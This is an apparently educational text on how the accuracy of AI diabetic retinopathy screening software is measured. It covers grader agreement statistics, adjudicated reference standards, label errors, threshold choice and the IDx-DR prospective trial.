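The percentage of images on which two graders agree is a flattering measure when most eyes are healthy. Two people who each called 90% of eyes healthy at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of images on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016), a guide for English screening staff, gives an example with 100 images. One grader refers 40 of them, the final grader refers 20, and they agree on 80 images. By chance they would both refer 8 (40% of 20) and both pass 48 (60% of 80), making 56 agreements. Kappa is therefore (80 − 56) / (100 − 56), or about 0.55.

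Plain kappa treats a confusion between no disease and mild disease as seriously as one between no disease and proliferative disease. The quadratic-weighted form penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of grades between the two answers, so one grade apart costs 1, two cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. The formula is

κ_w = 1 − (total penalty observed) / (total penalty expected by chance).

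*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compares the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with the consensus of three retina specialists on 1,810 images. The two grades differed by one step on 157 images, by two steps on 34 and by four steps on one. Weighted kappa here squares the number of steps, which gives a total penalty of 157 + 136 + 16 = 309. Random matching would have produced about 2,394. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 309/2,394, or 0.87, while plain kappa for the same table is 0.65. A reader comparing kappas from two papers needs to check which kind each one used.

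A high weighted kappa can also hide errors at the referral threshold. The same ophthalmologists had a kappa of 0.87 but missed 16% of the images that the specialists graded as moderate or worse. PHE Screening advises never reporting kappa without the table it was calculated from.

### From one reader to a panel

The cheapest procedure is to use one reader. In the Italian study *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, that reader was a consultant with more than fifteen years' experience who did not see the software's results. This prevents the software from influencing the reader, but any mistake the reader makes still enters the reference standard.

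In a majority vote, three or more readers grade each image separately, and the most common grade becomes the label. This corrects one reader's mistake as long as the others don't make the same one. If three readers each miss a quarter of the diseased eyes, and their misses are unrelated, at least two of them will miss the same eye about 16% of the time, so the vote finds about 84% of the diseased eyes instead of 75%. Sometimes all three readers give different grades and there is no majority. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* used three consultants and excluded such eyes from the analysis. Those eyes were probably among the hardest to grade, so excluding them likely made the tool look better.

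In arbitration, two readers grade each image and a third person, usually more senior, decides when they disagree, as in the Liberian study *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*. This saves a lot of specialist time, but if both readers miss the same haemorrhage and agree on the grade, the arbitrator never sees the image.

*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared these three procedures on 129 eyes at the Wisconsin Reading Center, using readers with more than ten years' experience. The team ran each procedure twice to see how often it gave the same eye the same grade. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three and highest for majority vote. But majority vote left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other procedures, and the team recommended two readers with an arbitrator as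 the gold standard. The experiment measured repeatability, so a mistake shared by readers who trained at the same centre would count as agreement.

The most expensive procedure is adjudication to consensus. Several experts grade every image separately, then re-examine and discuss the ones they disagree about until they all accept one grade.

### What discussion changed

Krause and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured what adjudication adds. They used 1,958 photographs, 1,813 of them fully gradable, from clinics in EyePACS, an American screening network. Three retina specialists graded the photographs independently. Each specialist then reviewed every image they disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until the three reached a consensus. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without joining the discussion. The table gives each one's accuracy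 in detecting moderate or worse retinopathy, with the specialists' final consensus as the reference standard.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Individual retina specialists, before discussion | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists, before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
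| Krause and colleagues' software | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Retina specialists grading alone missed between a fifth and a quarter of the images that the panel later agreed were diseased. A majority vote among the specialists would have missed 25 of the 210 diseased images and called 22 of those completely healthy. At least two of the three specialists must have changed their minds about each of the 25 after discussion. Discussion also lowered ten images from moderate to mild or no disease.

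The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 16.2% of the disease, close to the 16% expected if each grader's misses were independent. So most of their misses look like individual slips, which voting can reduce. But this comparison can't detect a lesion that everybody overlooked, because the consensus grade for that eye would also be healthy.

A retina specialist went through all 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus differed and recorded a likely reason for each.

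| Reason | Images |
|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 |
| Dust or another artefact confused with a lesion | 39 |
| Haemorrhage confused with microaneurysm | 30 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 |
| Doubt about whether a haemorrhage was present | 19 |
| Other reasons, including three cases of missed new vessels | 10 |

Most of these errors involved early disease. The ophthalmologists' majority grade was moderate or worse for all 66 images with severe or proliferative disease, so a programme that followed those grades would have referred all of those patients.

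The specialists also found that they had drawn the boundaries between grades differently. They agreed on more precise definitions as they worked, and later said they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. Their consensus partly reflects conventions that the three of them worked out, and another panel might have chosen different ones.

To test how much a consensus grade depends on the panel, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, passing each disputed image from one grader to the next until they agreed, and two of these also used a structured list of features to look for. Agreement between the remote panels and the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.921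 to 0.963, and the panels with the list needed fewer rounds. This is good evidence that a consensus grade doesn't depend much on which specialists are on the panel, although weighted kappa gives only a small penalty to one-step differences, including those that change whether a patient is referred.

Regular meetings can also help graders agree. In the 2025 study *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two retina fellows reached a kappa of 0.91 on the International scale after eight consensus meetings. Their measurements of how much of the retina had lost its blood supply still agreed only moderately.

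### A small adjudicated set

Adjudicating all 1.6 million training images would have been far too expensive, so Krause and colleagues adjudicated a separate set of 3,737, about 0.22% as many. They used these as a tuning set, to choose between versions of the network with different designs, settings and image sizes, rather than to train the network directly.

Better labels made the benefit of larger images easier to see. The 2016 Google system shrank each photograph to 299 pixels across. A microaneurysm may occupy one pixel or less at that size, compared with about seven at 779 pixels across. Krause and colleagues increased the image size and measured how well networks separated eyes with any retinopathy from healthy ones. The area under the curve rose by only about 1% when they used the specialists' majority vote as the reference standard, but it rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the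 adjudicated grades. Sharper images probably let the network find microaneurysms that the majority had missed, which were counted as false alarms under the majority vote. A developer with only the majority vote could reasonably have decided that larger images weren't worth the extra computing.

For moderate or worse disease, the area under the curve rose from 0.942 for the original model to 0.986 for the final one. In the abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), Krause and colleagues give the starting figure as 0.934 and attribute the improvement to the adjudicated tuning set and higher-resolution images. Larger images alone raised the original model's figure to 0.960. But the final model also had many more training images and a newer design, and it combined the predictions of ten networks. Krause and colleagues didn't report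 a version with all the other changes but an ordinary tuning set, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from adjudication.

### Scoring against a reference that makes mistakes

Suppose that 10,000 people attend screening and 1,000 of them have referable disease. The graders who supply the reference standard have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so they correctly identify 900 of the people with referable disease and wrongly label 450 of the other 9,000 as having it. Now suppose that a perfect system is scored against those grades.

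| | Graders say disease | Graders say no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system says disease | 900 | 100 |
| Perfect system says no disease | 450 | 8,550 |

The perfect system's measured sensitivity is 900 / 1,350, or 67%, and its measured specificity is 8,550 / 8,650, or 99%. All 550 of its apparent errors are the graders' errors. A perfect system's measured sensitivity always equals the graders' positive predictive value, because the system agrees with a positive grade only when that grade is correct. Measured sensitivity therefore depends on how common the disease is. If 30% of people had referable disease, the same system and graders would give a measured sensitivity of 89%.

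The graders in this example are invented, but real graders' errors would distort measured accuracy in a similar way. One of the ophthalmologists in Krause and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of 74.9% and a specificity of 97.9% against the consensus grades. If the consensus is taken as the truth, a perfect system tested against that ophthalmologist's grades on the same images would have a measured sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 97%.

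Graders' mistakes can also make software look better than it is. A system that had learned to copy the graders exactly, including their errors, would match them on all 10,000 people. It would score 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, although its true sensitivity would be 90% and its true specificity 95%. A third system might be as accurate as the graders but make unrelated mistakes.

| System | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
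|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 67% | 99% |
| As accurate as the graders, with unrelated errors | 90% | 95% | 62% | 94% |
| Copies the graders exactly | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A buyer who saw only the measured figures would choose the copy over the perfect system. The two equally accurate systems differ by 38 percentage points in measured sensitivity only because one makes the same mistakes as the graders.

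If researchers know how accurate the reference standard is, they can try to correct a test's measured accuracy for the standard's errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two such corrections using simulated data. The better one recovered the true accuracy well when the errors of the test and the reference were unrelated, but neither worked when the errors were substantially correlated. In one real example, the better correction raised the sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous changes, measured against biopsy, from 65% to 89%.

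The better correction formula gives the copying system a sensitivity of 151%, which is impossible, so a researcher would notice the error. But if the software shared only some of the graders' mistakes, the formula could give a believable sensitivity that was still too high. Some shared mistakes are very likely, because software and graders usually work from the same photographs.

### Random errors and shared errors

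Random label errors do less harm in training than in testing. Guan and colleagues trained a network on a standard collection of handwritten digits for which the right answers are known. The network misread 1.0% of the test digits when the training labels were correct, 2.3% when half of them were changed to random wrong digits, and only 8.2% when 80% were wrong. It could still learn because the right answer remained the most common label for each digit, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong one. At that error rate, however, 60,000 labels trained the network only about as well as 1,000 correct ones.

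Errors that follow a pattern don't average out in this way. If every labeller read a certain style of 1 as a 7, the network would learn to do the same, and more labels from the same people would reinforce the mistake. Similarly, if graders routinely took dust spots for microaneurysms, the network would learn to do so too.

Some errors come from a doctor's consistent habits that other doctors don't share. Guan and colleagues built a network that predicted the individual grades of 30 doctors, plus one combined prediction for those who had graded fewer images, and then learned how much weight to give each prediction. On 3,547 images with adjudicated grades, its grade on the five-level scale was wrong 20.6% of the time, compared with 23.8% for a network trained on the doctors' average opinion. For whether disease was referable, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 9.9%. The method can reduce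 the influence of an unreliable doctor, but it can't detect a mistake that all the doctors make.

Guan and colleagues also removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had graded the test images. Otherwise the network might have learned those doctors' habits and scored higher on the test for matching them. Other developers could take the same precaution.

The labelling process can also introduce shared errors. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues had one senior and two junior specialists correct marks that a program had already made on 16 photographs. Agreement rose sharply, but about 90% of the final marks came directly from the program. The specialists deleted 37 of its marks between them, but two or more agreed on only nine of those deletions. They still disagreed about what needed correcting, and their labels matched mainly because they left most of the marks unchanged. A developer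 who tested similar software against these labels would partly be measuring how closely it matched the original program.

Sending only the disagreements to experts can also make software look more accurate than it is, because the experts don't review errors it shares with the human grader. In Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared software with the national programme's regional graders. If the software and the regional grader gave the same severity and no specialist had adjudicated the image, their shared grade became the reference standard. Suppose the software and the grader each miss 100 of 1,000 people with disease, including 50 whom both miss, and specialists settle every disagreement correctly. Those 50 count as healthy, so the software appears to have found 900 of 950 cases, a sensitivity of 94.7% instead of 90%. The systematic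 review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that methodologists generally advise against re-testing only the disagreements because it gives biased estimates.

If three doctors' grades are the reference standard, a test cannot show that software is better than those doctors, because it counts every disagreement with their answer as an error, even when the software is right. Krause and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring both the software and ophthalmologists against a separate panel's consensus. The software found much more of the disease than any individual ophthalmologist but gave more false alarms, and the team claimed only that it was about as good as the ophthalmologists. The comparison with the retina specialists is less fair, since their own opinions went into the consensus.

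A stricter panel can still miss lesions. Krause and colleagues' three specialists discussed only the images they had graded differently, so they never discussed a lesion that all three had overlooked. To find such lesions, researchers need information beyond the original photograph, such as the wide stereo photographs and macular scans that Abràmoff and colleagues used in American primary care clinics.

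### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answer

Latent class methods treat each person's true condition as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results, and the share of people with each combination is enough to estimate how common the disease is and each test's sensitivity and specificity, seven unknowns in all. Two tests in one population don't provide enough information.

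The basic versions of these methods assume that, among eyes with the same true condition, one test's errors are unrelated to another's. That is hard to defend when the tests are three graders looking at the same blurred photograph. If they all miss the same faint lesion, their agreement counts as evidence that the eye is healthy. Other versions allow for related errors, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* examines them by simulation. But each added relationship is another unknown to estimate, so researchers need more tests or further assumptions.

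*The use of statistical methodology to determine the accuracy of grading* (Oke, Stratton and colleagues, 2016) relied on repeated visits instead of several tests. It analysed 65,839 screening grades from 14,187 people in Gloucestershire, using a model that estimated the most likely course of each person's disease. If someone's grades went from no disease to disease in both eyes and back, the model usually classified one grade as a mistake. It estimated that 21.6% of all grades were wrong, mostly because graders confused no disease with background disease. Overgrading was about three times as common as undergrading. For referral, the estimated false-positive rate was 2.2%, and graders missed an estimated 11% of referable disease.

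These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how the disease behaves. Oke and colleagues assumed that referable disease never returns to a milder stage without treatment. Yet after about a quarter of the referable maculopathy grades, the same person's next grade was below the referral threshold. If some of those people really had improved, the model counted a change in the eye as a grading error. The model can also miss errors that graders repeat. If they mistake a pigment spot for a microaneurysm every year, the grades are consistent, and the model would probably classify the spot as stable background disease.

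## Training the classifier and setting its threshold

A classifier for retinal photographs is a mathematical function that takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when referable disease looks more likely. Developers set the function's internal numbers, called weights, by repeatedly comparing its output with the labels. They then choose the operating point, or threshold. Gulshan and colleagues (2016) report results at two thresholds and test how many images and grades the method needs.

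### From pixels to a score

Gulshan and colleagues used a convolutional neural network with 22 million weights. Such a network passes small filters over the image. *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Quellec, Charrière and colleagues, 2016) gives typical filter sizes of three to five pixels across, with tens or hundreds of filters in each layer.

Suppose a three-by-three filter multiplies the middle pixel by −8 and each of its eight neighbours by 1, and adds the results. On a patch where every pixel has a brightness of 100, the total is 0. If the middle pixel is a dark dot with a brightness of 60, the total is 320. A thin, equally dark vessel crossing the middle of the patch in a straight line gives 240, so this filter alone separates microaneurysms from vessels poorly. The next layer applies its own filters to the map of these totals, and can respond to a dot that doesn't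 continue on either side. Pooling layers shrink the maps, so later filters cover more of the retina. After perhaps 10 to 30 layers, the network combines the remaining values into a score.

The numbers in these filters are among the weights set by training, not by hand. Weights can start at random, but Gulshan and colleagues started with those of a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, which sped up training and improved the result.

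### Adjusting the weights

Suppose the network gives a score of 0.30 to a photograph labelled referable, for which the right answer is 1. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the score given to the right answer, here 1.20. If the score rose to 0.35, the error would fall to 1.05. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers and calculates how much the error *E* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

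new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*.

The learning rate *η* is small, so one wrongly labelled photograph has little effect. The process goes through all the training images many times.

Gulshan and colleagues had 128,175 images from the American EyePACS network and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each image three to seven times. One grader saw 20 images and another saw 62,508. The team deliberately included extra diseased eyes, so 28% of the images assessed for referable disease had it, compared with about 8% in their American test set. A classifier score of 0.3 therefore shouldn't be read as a 30% chance of disease in an ordinary screening clinic.

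A network with 22 million weights can memorise its training images and then do badly on new ones. To limit this, the team trained on 80% of the images and used the other 20% as a tuning set, stopping when performance on it peaked. They trained ten networks this way and averaged their scores. Each network made four yes-or-no predictions: whether the image showed moderate or worse retinopathy, severe or worse retinopathy, or referable macular oedema, and whether it was fully gradable. An image counted as referable if it showed moderate or worse retinopathy, referable macular oedema, or both.

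The training labels didn't show where lesions were. Gulshan and colleagues think the network probably learned to recognise haemorrhages and microaneurysms anyway, but they couldn't say exactly which features it used. It might have used signs that doctors ignore, or quirks of particular cameras. They tried to reduce the risk of it relying on camera quirks by using images from many clinics and camera types.

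Quellec and colleagues calculated which pixels would most change their networks' scores if made slightly lighter or darker. The resulting maps located lesions, although the networks had learned only from whole-image grades. The simplest version of the method also highlighted dust on the lens and healthy tissue around lesions, so the team modified it to reduce these errors. A bright area on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network has found a real lesion.

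### Two test sets

Gulshan and colleagues tested the finished system on two sets of photographs that they had not used in training.

| | EyePACS-1 | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | American screening sites, 2015 | Three French hospitals, 2005–2010 |
| Images | 9,963 | 1,748 |
| Patients | 4,997 | 874 |
| Ophthalmologists grading each image | 8 | 7 |
| Fully gradable images | 8,788 | 1,745 |
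| Referable, among gradable images | 683 (7.8%) | 254 (14.6%) |
| Area under the curve | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| High-specificity point: sensitivity, specificity | 90.3%, 98.1% | 87.0%, 98.5% |
| High-sensitivity point: sensitivity, specificity | 97.5%, 93.4% | 96.1%, 93.9% |

An image was labelled referable if at least half the ophthalmologists judged it referable, so a four-four tie in EyePACS-1 counted as referable. All eight agreed on 85.6% of the non-referable images but on only 19.6% of the referable ones.

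The team had picked these ophthalmologists from the original panel of 54 because they were the most self-consistent graders. Some of them therefore supplied both training labels and test answers, which can make the network look more accurate than it is. Guan and colleagues later avoided this overlap. Gulshan and colleagues called for a test against experts who were not involved in development.

The comparison with individual doctors is biased in the other direction, in the doctors' favor, because each of the eight ophthalmologists cast one of the eight votes that decided the right answer, and the algorithm had no vote. In the blog post *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, Peng and Gulshan (2016) reported a combined score for sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 for the algorithm and a median of 0.91 for the ophthalmologists.

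### The ROC curve and what 0.991 means

At the highest threshold, the network refers nobody, so it finds no disease and raises no false alarms. As the threshold falls, both sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) rise, until the network refers everybody. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A doctor's yes-or-no judgments give a single point on the same graph.

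Random guessing produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, while a perfect test would go straight up the left-hand side and across the top, for an area of 1. As in Varadarajan and colleagues' oedema study, the area is the chance that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one. EyePACS-1 had 683 referable images and 8,105 others, which make about 5.5 million pairs, and the network scored the referable image higher in 99.1% of them. On average, about 73 of the non-referable images scored higher than a given referable one.

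Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. It depends on the threshold, so an area under the curve of 0.991 does not mean 99.1% accuracy, though people often read it that way. In EyePACS-1, accuracy was about 97.5% at the high-specificity point and 93.7% at the high-sensitivity point, which was intended for screening. It was lower at the screening point because most images were healthy and the classifier wrongly flagged more of them there. Calling every image healthy would have been 92.2% accurate but would have given an area of only 0.5.

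The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a software update halved every score, the area would stay the same, but a clinic that kept its old threshold would miss many cases. The area also averages over thresholds that no screening programme would choose, such as one that misses half the cases. Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold a clinic will use are much more informative for that clinic.

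### The cost of moving the threshold

Gulshan and colleagues chose both thresholds on the development images, before looking at the test results. Picking the thresholds that performed best on the test images would have made the results look better than a clinic could expect. The first threshold matched the specificity of the ophthalmologists who graded the development images, about 98%, to make the comparison with doctors easier. The second aimed for 97% sensitivity, since a screening test should miss few cases. The table shows the results at each threshold for the gradable EyePACS-1 images. The second column of figures is calculated from the published percentages.

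| | High-specificity point | High-sensitivity point |
|---|---|---|
| Referable images found | 617 | 666 |
| Referable images missed | 66 | 17 |
| False alarms | 150 | 535 |
| Correctly cleared | 7,955 | 7,570 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 55% |

Lowering the threshold found 49 more referable images and added 385 false alarms, or about eight for each extra image found. In Messidor-2, where disease was nearly twice as common, the same change added only about three false alarms per extra image. A service with spare appointments might accept eight, but one with a long waiting list might not, because the extra healthy patients would delay treatment for people who need it.

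These figures leave out the 1,158 EyePACS-1 images that were not fully gradable. In a separate analysis, Gulshan and colleagues counted poor image quality as a reason for referral and tested whether the network could detect that too. At the high-sensitivity point, sensitivity was 96.7%, but specificity fell to 84.0%. The system flagged 16 of every 100 images that needed no referral, up from about seven.

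A threshold value has meaning only within its own system. *Results of Automated Retinal Image Analysis for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a Kenyan study, used a threshold of 0.04 for an older University of Iowa program that also produced a score from 0 to 1. Earlier work had found a sensitivity of 91.6% at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, the program would have missed far more disease.

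### How many images and how many grades

To find out how much data the method needed, Gulshan and colleagues trained new networks on random samples of 208 to 103,698 images. They compared the networks' specificity at the threshold that gave 97% sensitivity on the tuning set. Performance levelled off at around 60,000 images, of which about 17,000 were referable.

That figure applies to more images of the same kind. The team thought images from new clinics might still improve performance. The gain from larger samples may also have been partly obscured by errors in the tuning grades. Krause and colleagues similarly found later that most of the benefit of sharper images did not show up when grades were decided by majority vote.

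The team then varied the number of grades per image. Extra grades on the training images brought no improvement, which fits Guan and colleagues' finding that random label errors largely cancel out in training. But measured performance was 36% lower when the tuning images had one grade each instead of an average of 4.5.

This second experiment changed only the grades used to score the network, so the drop shows how badly a single grader's errors can distort a measurement. Suppose one grader wrongly marks some healthy eyes as referable, and the network correctly gives those eyes low scores. To reach 97% sensitivity against that grader, the threshold has to be low enough to flag many of them, which also flags large numbers of other healthy eyes. Gulshan and colleagues recommended putting extra grading effort into the images used for evaluation. Krause and colleagues did so with their small adjudicated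 tuning set.

### Detecting lesions first

Gulshan and colleagues' design is end-to-end, meaning that the network grades the photograph directly and people label only the whole image. The Iowa program, which became IDx-DR, works in two steps. According to Abràmoff and colleagues' 2018 trial paper, separate algorithms detect microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and another combines their outputs into a result for the patient. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retina. Most of the detectors are convolutional networks, but the one for microaneurysms uses an older kind of filter bank.

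Experts designed the image analysis in the early Iowa detectors by hand. *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (Abràmoff and Lou, 2016) measured the effect of adding deep learning to an otherwise almost identical program. On Messidor-2, sensitivity stayed at 96.8%, but specificity rose from about 59% to 87.0%, which cut false alarms from about 41 to 13 in every 100 people without referable disease. The program therefore gained much of the benefit of deep learning while keeping separate lesion detectors.

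Abràmoff and colleagues argue that these detectors look for signs that doctors have used for over a century and that are the same in every ethnic group, so the software should be less prone to racial bias. A reviewer can also inspect the detectors' outputs to see why the system flagged a patient. Because the detectors partly overlap, a small disturbance in the image is less likely to change the result. *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) tested this last claim on photographs of referable disease. Slightly changing a limited number of pixels misled whole-image networks significantly more often than lesion-based ones.

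The evidence for these advantages is fairly thin. Several of Shah's co-authors worked for the company that makes IDx-DR, and their images were altered to fool a network, not to reproduce the blur and poor lighting of an ordinary clinic. The argument about bias is plausible, but a haemorrhage detector can still do worse against a background colour that was rare in its training patches, and only testing in different groups can show whether it does.

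End-to-end training is attractive mainly because it can use grades a screening programme has already recorded. Quellec, Lamard and colleagues (2019), in *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, built their OphtAI system from a Paris programme's archive of 763,848 images, with no lesions marked by hand. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues found that specialists agree much better on whole-image grades than on lesion marks. A lesion detector therefore has to learn from less reliable labels.

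Quellec and colleagues compared OphtAI with the published results for IDx-DR on Messidor-2, using the same reference standard. OphtAI had an area under the curve of 0.989 and IDx-DR 0.980. At a specificity of 87.0%, OphtAI's sensitivity was 99.0%, compared with 96.8% for IDx-DR. The team called the difference significant, but 0.989 lies inside the confidence interval for IDx-DR, 0.968 to 0.992. OphtAI had also been trained on French photographs, like those in Messidor-2, and some of the team worked for companies involved with the product. The two systems were trained on different images, so the comparison was not a fair test of their designs.

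Results on the same public photographs may not be directly comparable. *Automated Identification of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Deep Learning* (2017) reported an area under the curve of 0.94 on Messidor-2 for another end-to-end system, well below Gulshan and colleagues' 0.990. But that system separated healthy eyes from eyes with any retinopathy, including the faint early cases that graders find hardest. Gulshan and colleagues also had seven ophthalmologists regrade the set, whereas the IDx-DR and OphtAI results used grades from three.

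### Do newer models need fewer labels?

Since 2022, researchers have reduced the number of graded images needed for training by first training networks on ungraded ones. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes RETFound, a "foundation model" meant for adaptation to many tasks. The researchers hid three-quarters of each of 904,170 retinal photographs and trained the network to fill in the missing parts, which needs no expert because the original image supplies the answer. They trained a separate version on OCT scans. They then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they continued its training on graded photographs. RETFound matched the next-best model at grading retinopathy with 45% of the labelled training images in Messidor-2 and 50% in an Indian set. *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, a review, reports a larger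 reduction for Google's REMEDIS, which needed 93% fewer labels to adapt to macular oedema photographs from a different camera and population.

It's less clear that the first stage has to use retinal images. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RETFound and much smaller general networks on four eye-disease tasks. Pretraining always helped, but RETFound performed best only at five-level retinopathy grading. Even on that task it graded only 71% of images correctly, although its area under the curve was 0.932. The task used 143,669 graded images, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain RETFound's advantage.

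In *FOCUS*, a benchmark from September 2026, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of model on ten public datasets and found general networks ahead. They left the image networks unchanged and used graded photographs only to train a simple final layer. They also tested, without further training, models that can answer questions about images. The table gives average areas under the curve for referable retinopathy.

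| Model | Graded photographs used to adapt it | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| General image networks | Yes, for the final layer | 0.850 |
| Retinal image networks, including RETFound | Yes, for the final layer | 0.697 |
| General models that match images to text | None | 0.596 |
| General language models that read images | None | 0.651 |
| Medical language models that read images | None | 0.844 |

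Isztl and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion about RETFound because they retrained the whole network, whereas Restrepo and colleagues only added a layer to it. A clinic with few graded images would probably prefer the less demanding approach of adding a layer, for which these results favour a general network.

The medical language models had almost the same area under the ROC curve as the adapted general networks without seeing any graded photographs from the test collections, although they had already received expert input through training on medical material. Their accuracy was lower, at 77.5% compared with 85.8%. When the researchers fine-tuned language models on graded photographs, average accuracy across all the tasks rose by 3.3 percentage points on held-out images from the same collections, while the area rose by only 0.004, so the labels had mostly corrected the models'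 threshold between yes and no.

General models did poorly in the FOCUS benchmark without adaptation. *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with CLIP-based Ranking-Aware Adaptation* (2026) similarly found that a general image-text model graded far better after training on retinal photographs. But the general language models in FOCUS were Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-NeXT, and the benchmark did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may need less adaptation.

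Researchers still score all these models against expert grades. Restrepo and colleagues used the labels that came with the ten datasets, which followed different grading protocols. Zhou and colleagues tested RETFound on one dataset that three specialists had adjudicated and another that a single clinician may have graded.

Pretraining does not reduce the number of graded images needed to test the software. If the software finds 90 of 100 referable images, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 82% to 95%. Where 8% of images are referable, a tester needs about 1,250 graded images to obtain those 100.

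## Measuring accuracy in a prospective clinic study

Tests on stored photographs use pictures that somebody has already taken and selected. In a prospective study, researchers fix the software and the rules for judging it, then enrol patients and photograph them. The result reflects the whole procedure, including the camera, its operator and the patients whose pupils are too small for a good photograph. Accuracy is often lower than on stored photographs. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of about 97% on the Messidor-2 photographs, but Abràmoff and colleagues measured 87.2% for an almost identical version in their 2018 trial in American primary care. They attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's own pictures. They also note that clinic staff took poorer photographs than specialists would and that the patients were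 less selected.

### Decisions before the first patient

Researchers first have to define who will use the software and which patients they will screen. The IDx-DR trial enrolled people aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no diagnosed retinopathy. It excluded anyone with symptoms (persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters) and anyone who had had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery. Ordinary clinic staff operated the camera. They had to declare that they had never photographed eyes before, and they received four hours of training. Using expert photographers would probably have produced better results, but those results would have been of little use to clinics without such experts.

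The software version and its threshold also have to be fixed so nobody can adjust them to suit the trial's patients. A contractor locked IDx-DR before the trial, did all the maintenance, and held the images and results. The manufacturer, IDx, had no access until the data were final.

These precautions mattered because IDx paid for the trial and all three people who designed it had financial ties to the company. Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee, and the inventor on related patents. Folk was a shareholder. Lavin, who analysed the data, received consultancy fees. The other two authors declared no competing interests.

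The trial would count as a success if it ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The planners assumed true values of 85% and 82.5%, and calculated that they needed 149 people with disease and 682 without. In their abstract, Abràmoff and colleagues say that the software exceeded these higher figures. For specificity this is well supported, since the whole 95% confidence interval, 88.3% to 92.7%, lies above 82.5%. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, which rules out 75%, but a true value of 82% or 84%, below the assumed 85%, remains quite possible.

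### Enrolling and grading the patients

In a consecutive series, a clinic invites every eligible patient in the order they arrive, so nobody can pick the easy cases. The IDx-DR trial departed from this midway, when its sites began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with disease. The statistician who triggered the change did not know the software's results or the patients' grades. The analysis included 819 people. Of the 319 from this enriched group, 32% had disease, compared with 19% of the other 500.

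Enrichment can distort both sensitivity and specificity. The team had planned a correction for specificity, which raised it from the observed 89.5% to the published 90.7%. They planned none for sensitivity because enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases. Severe disease is easier to detect, so sensitivity might have been a little lower without enrichment.

Each participant had two sets of photographs taken. First, a member of the clinic staff took two 45-degree photographs of each eye, and the software checked their quality. If they were not good enough after three attempts, the staff member gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and made three more attempts. Then a certified photographer used a different camera to take wide stereo photographs and an OCT scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Reading Center graded the stereo photographs, and the majority grade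 became the reference standard. A participant counted as having the disease if the worse eye was at ETDRS level 35 or above or showed clinically significant macular oedema.

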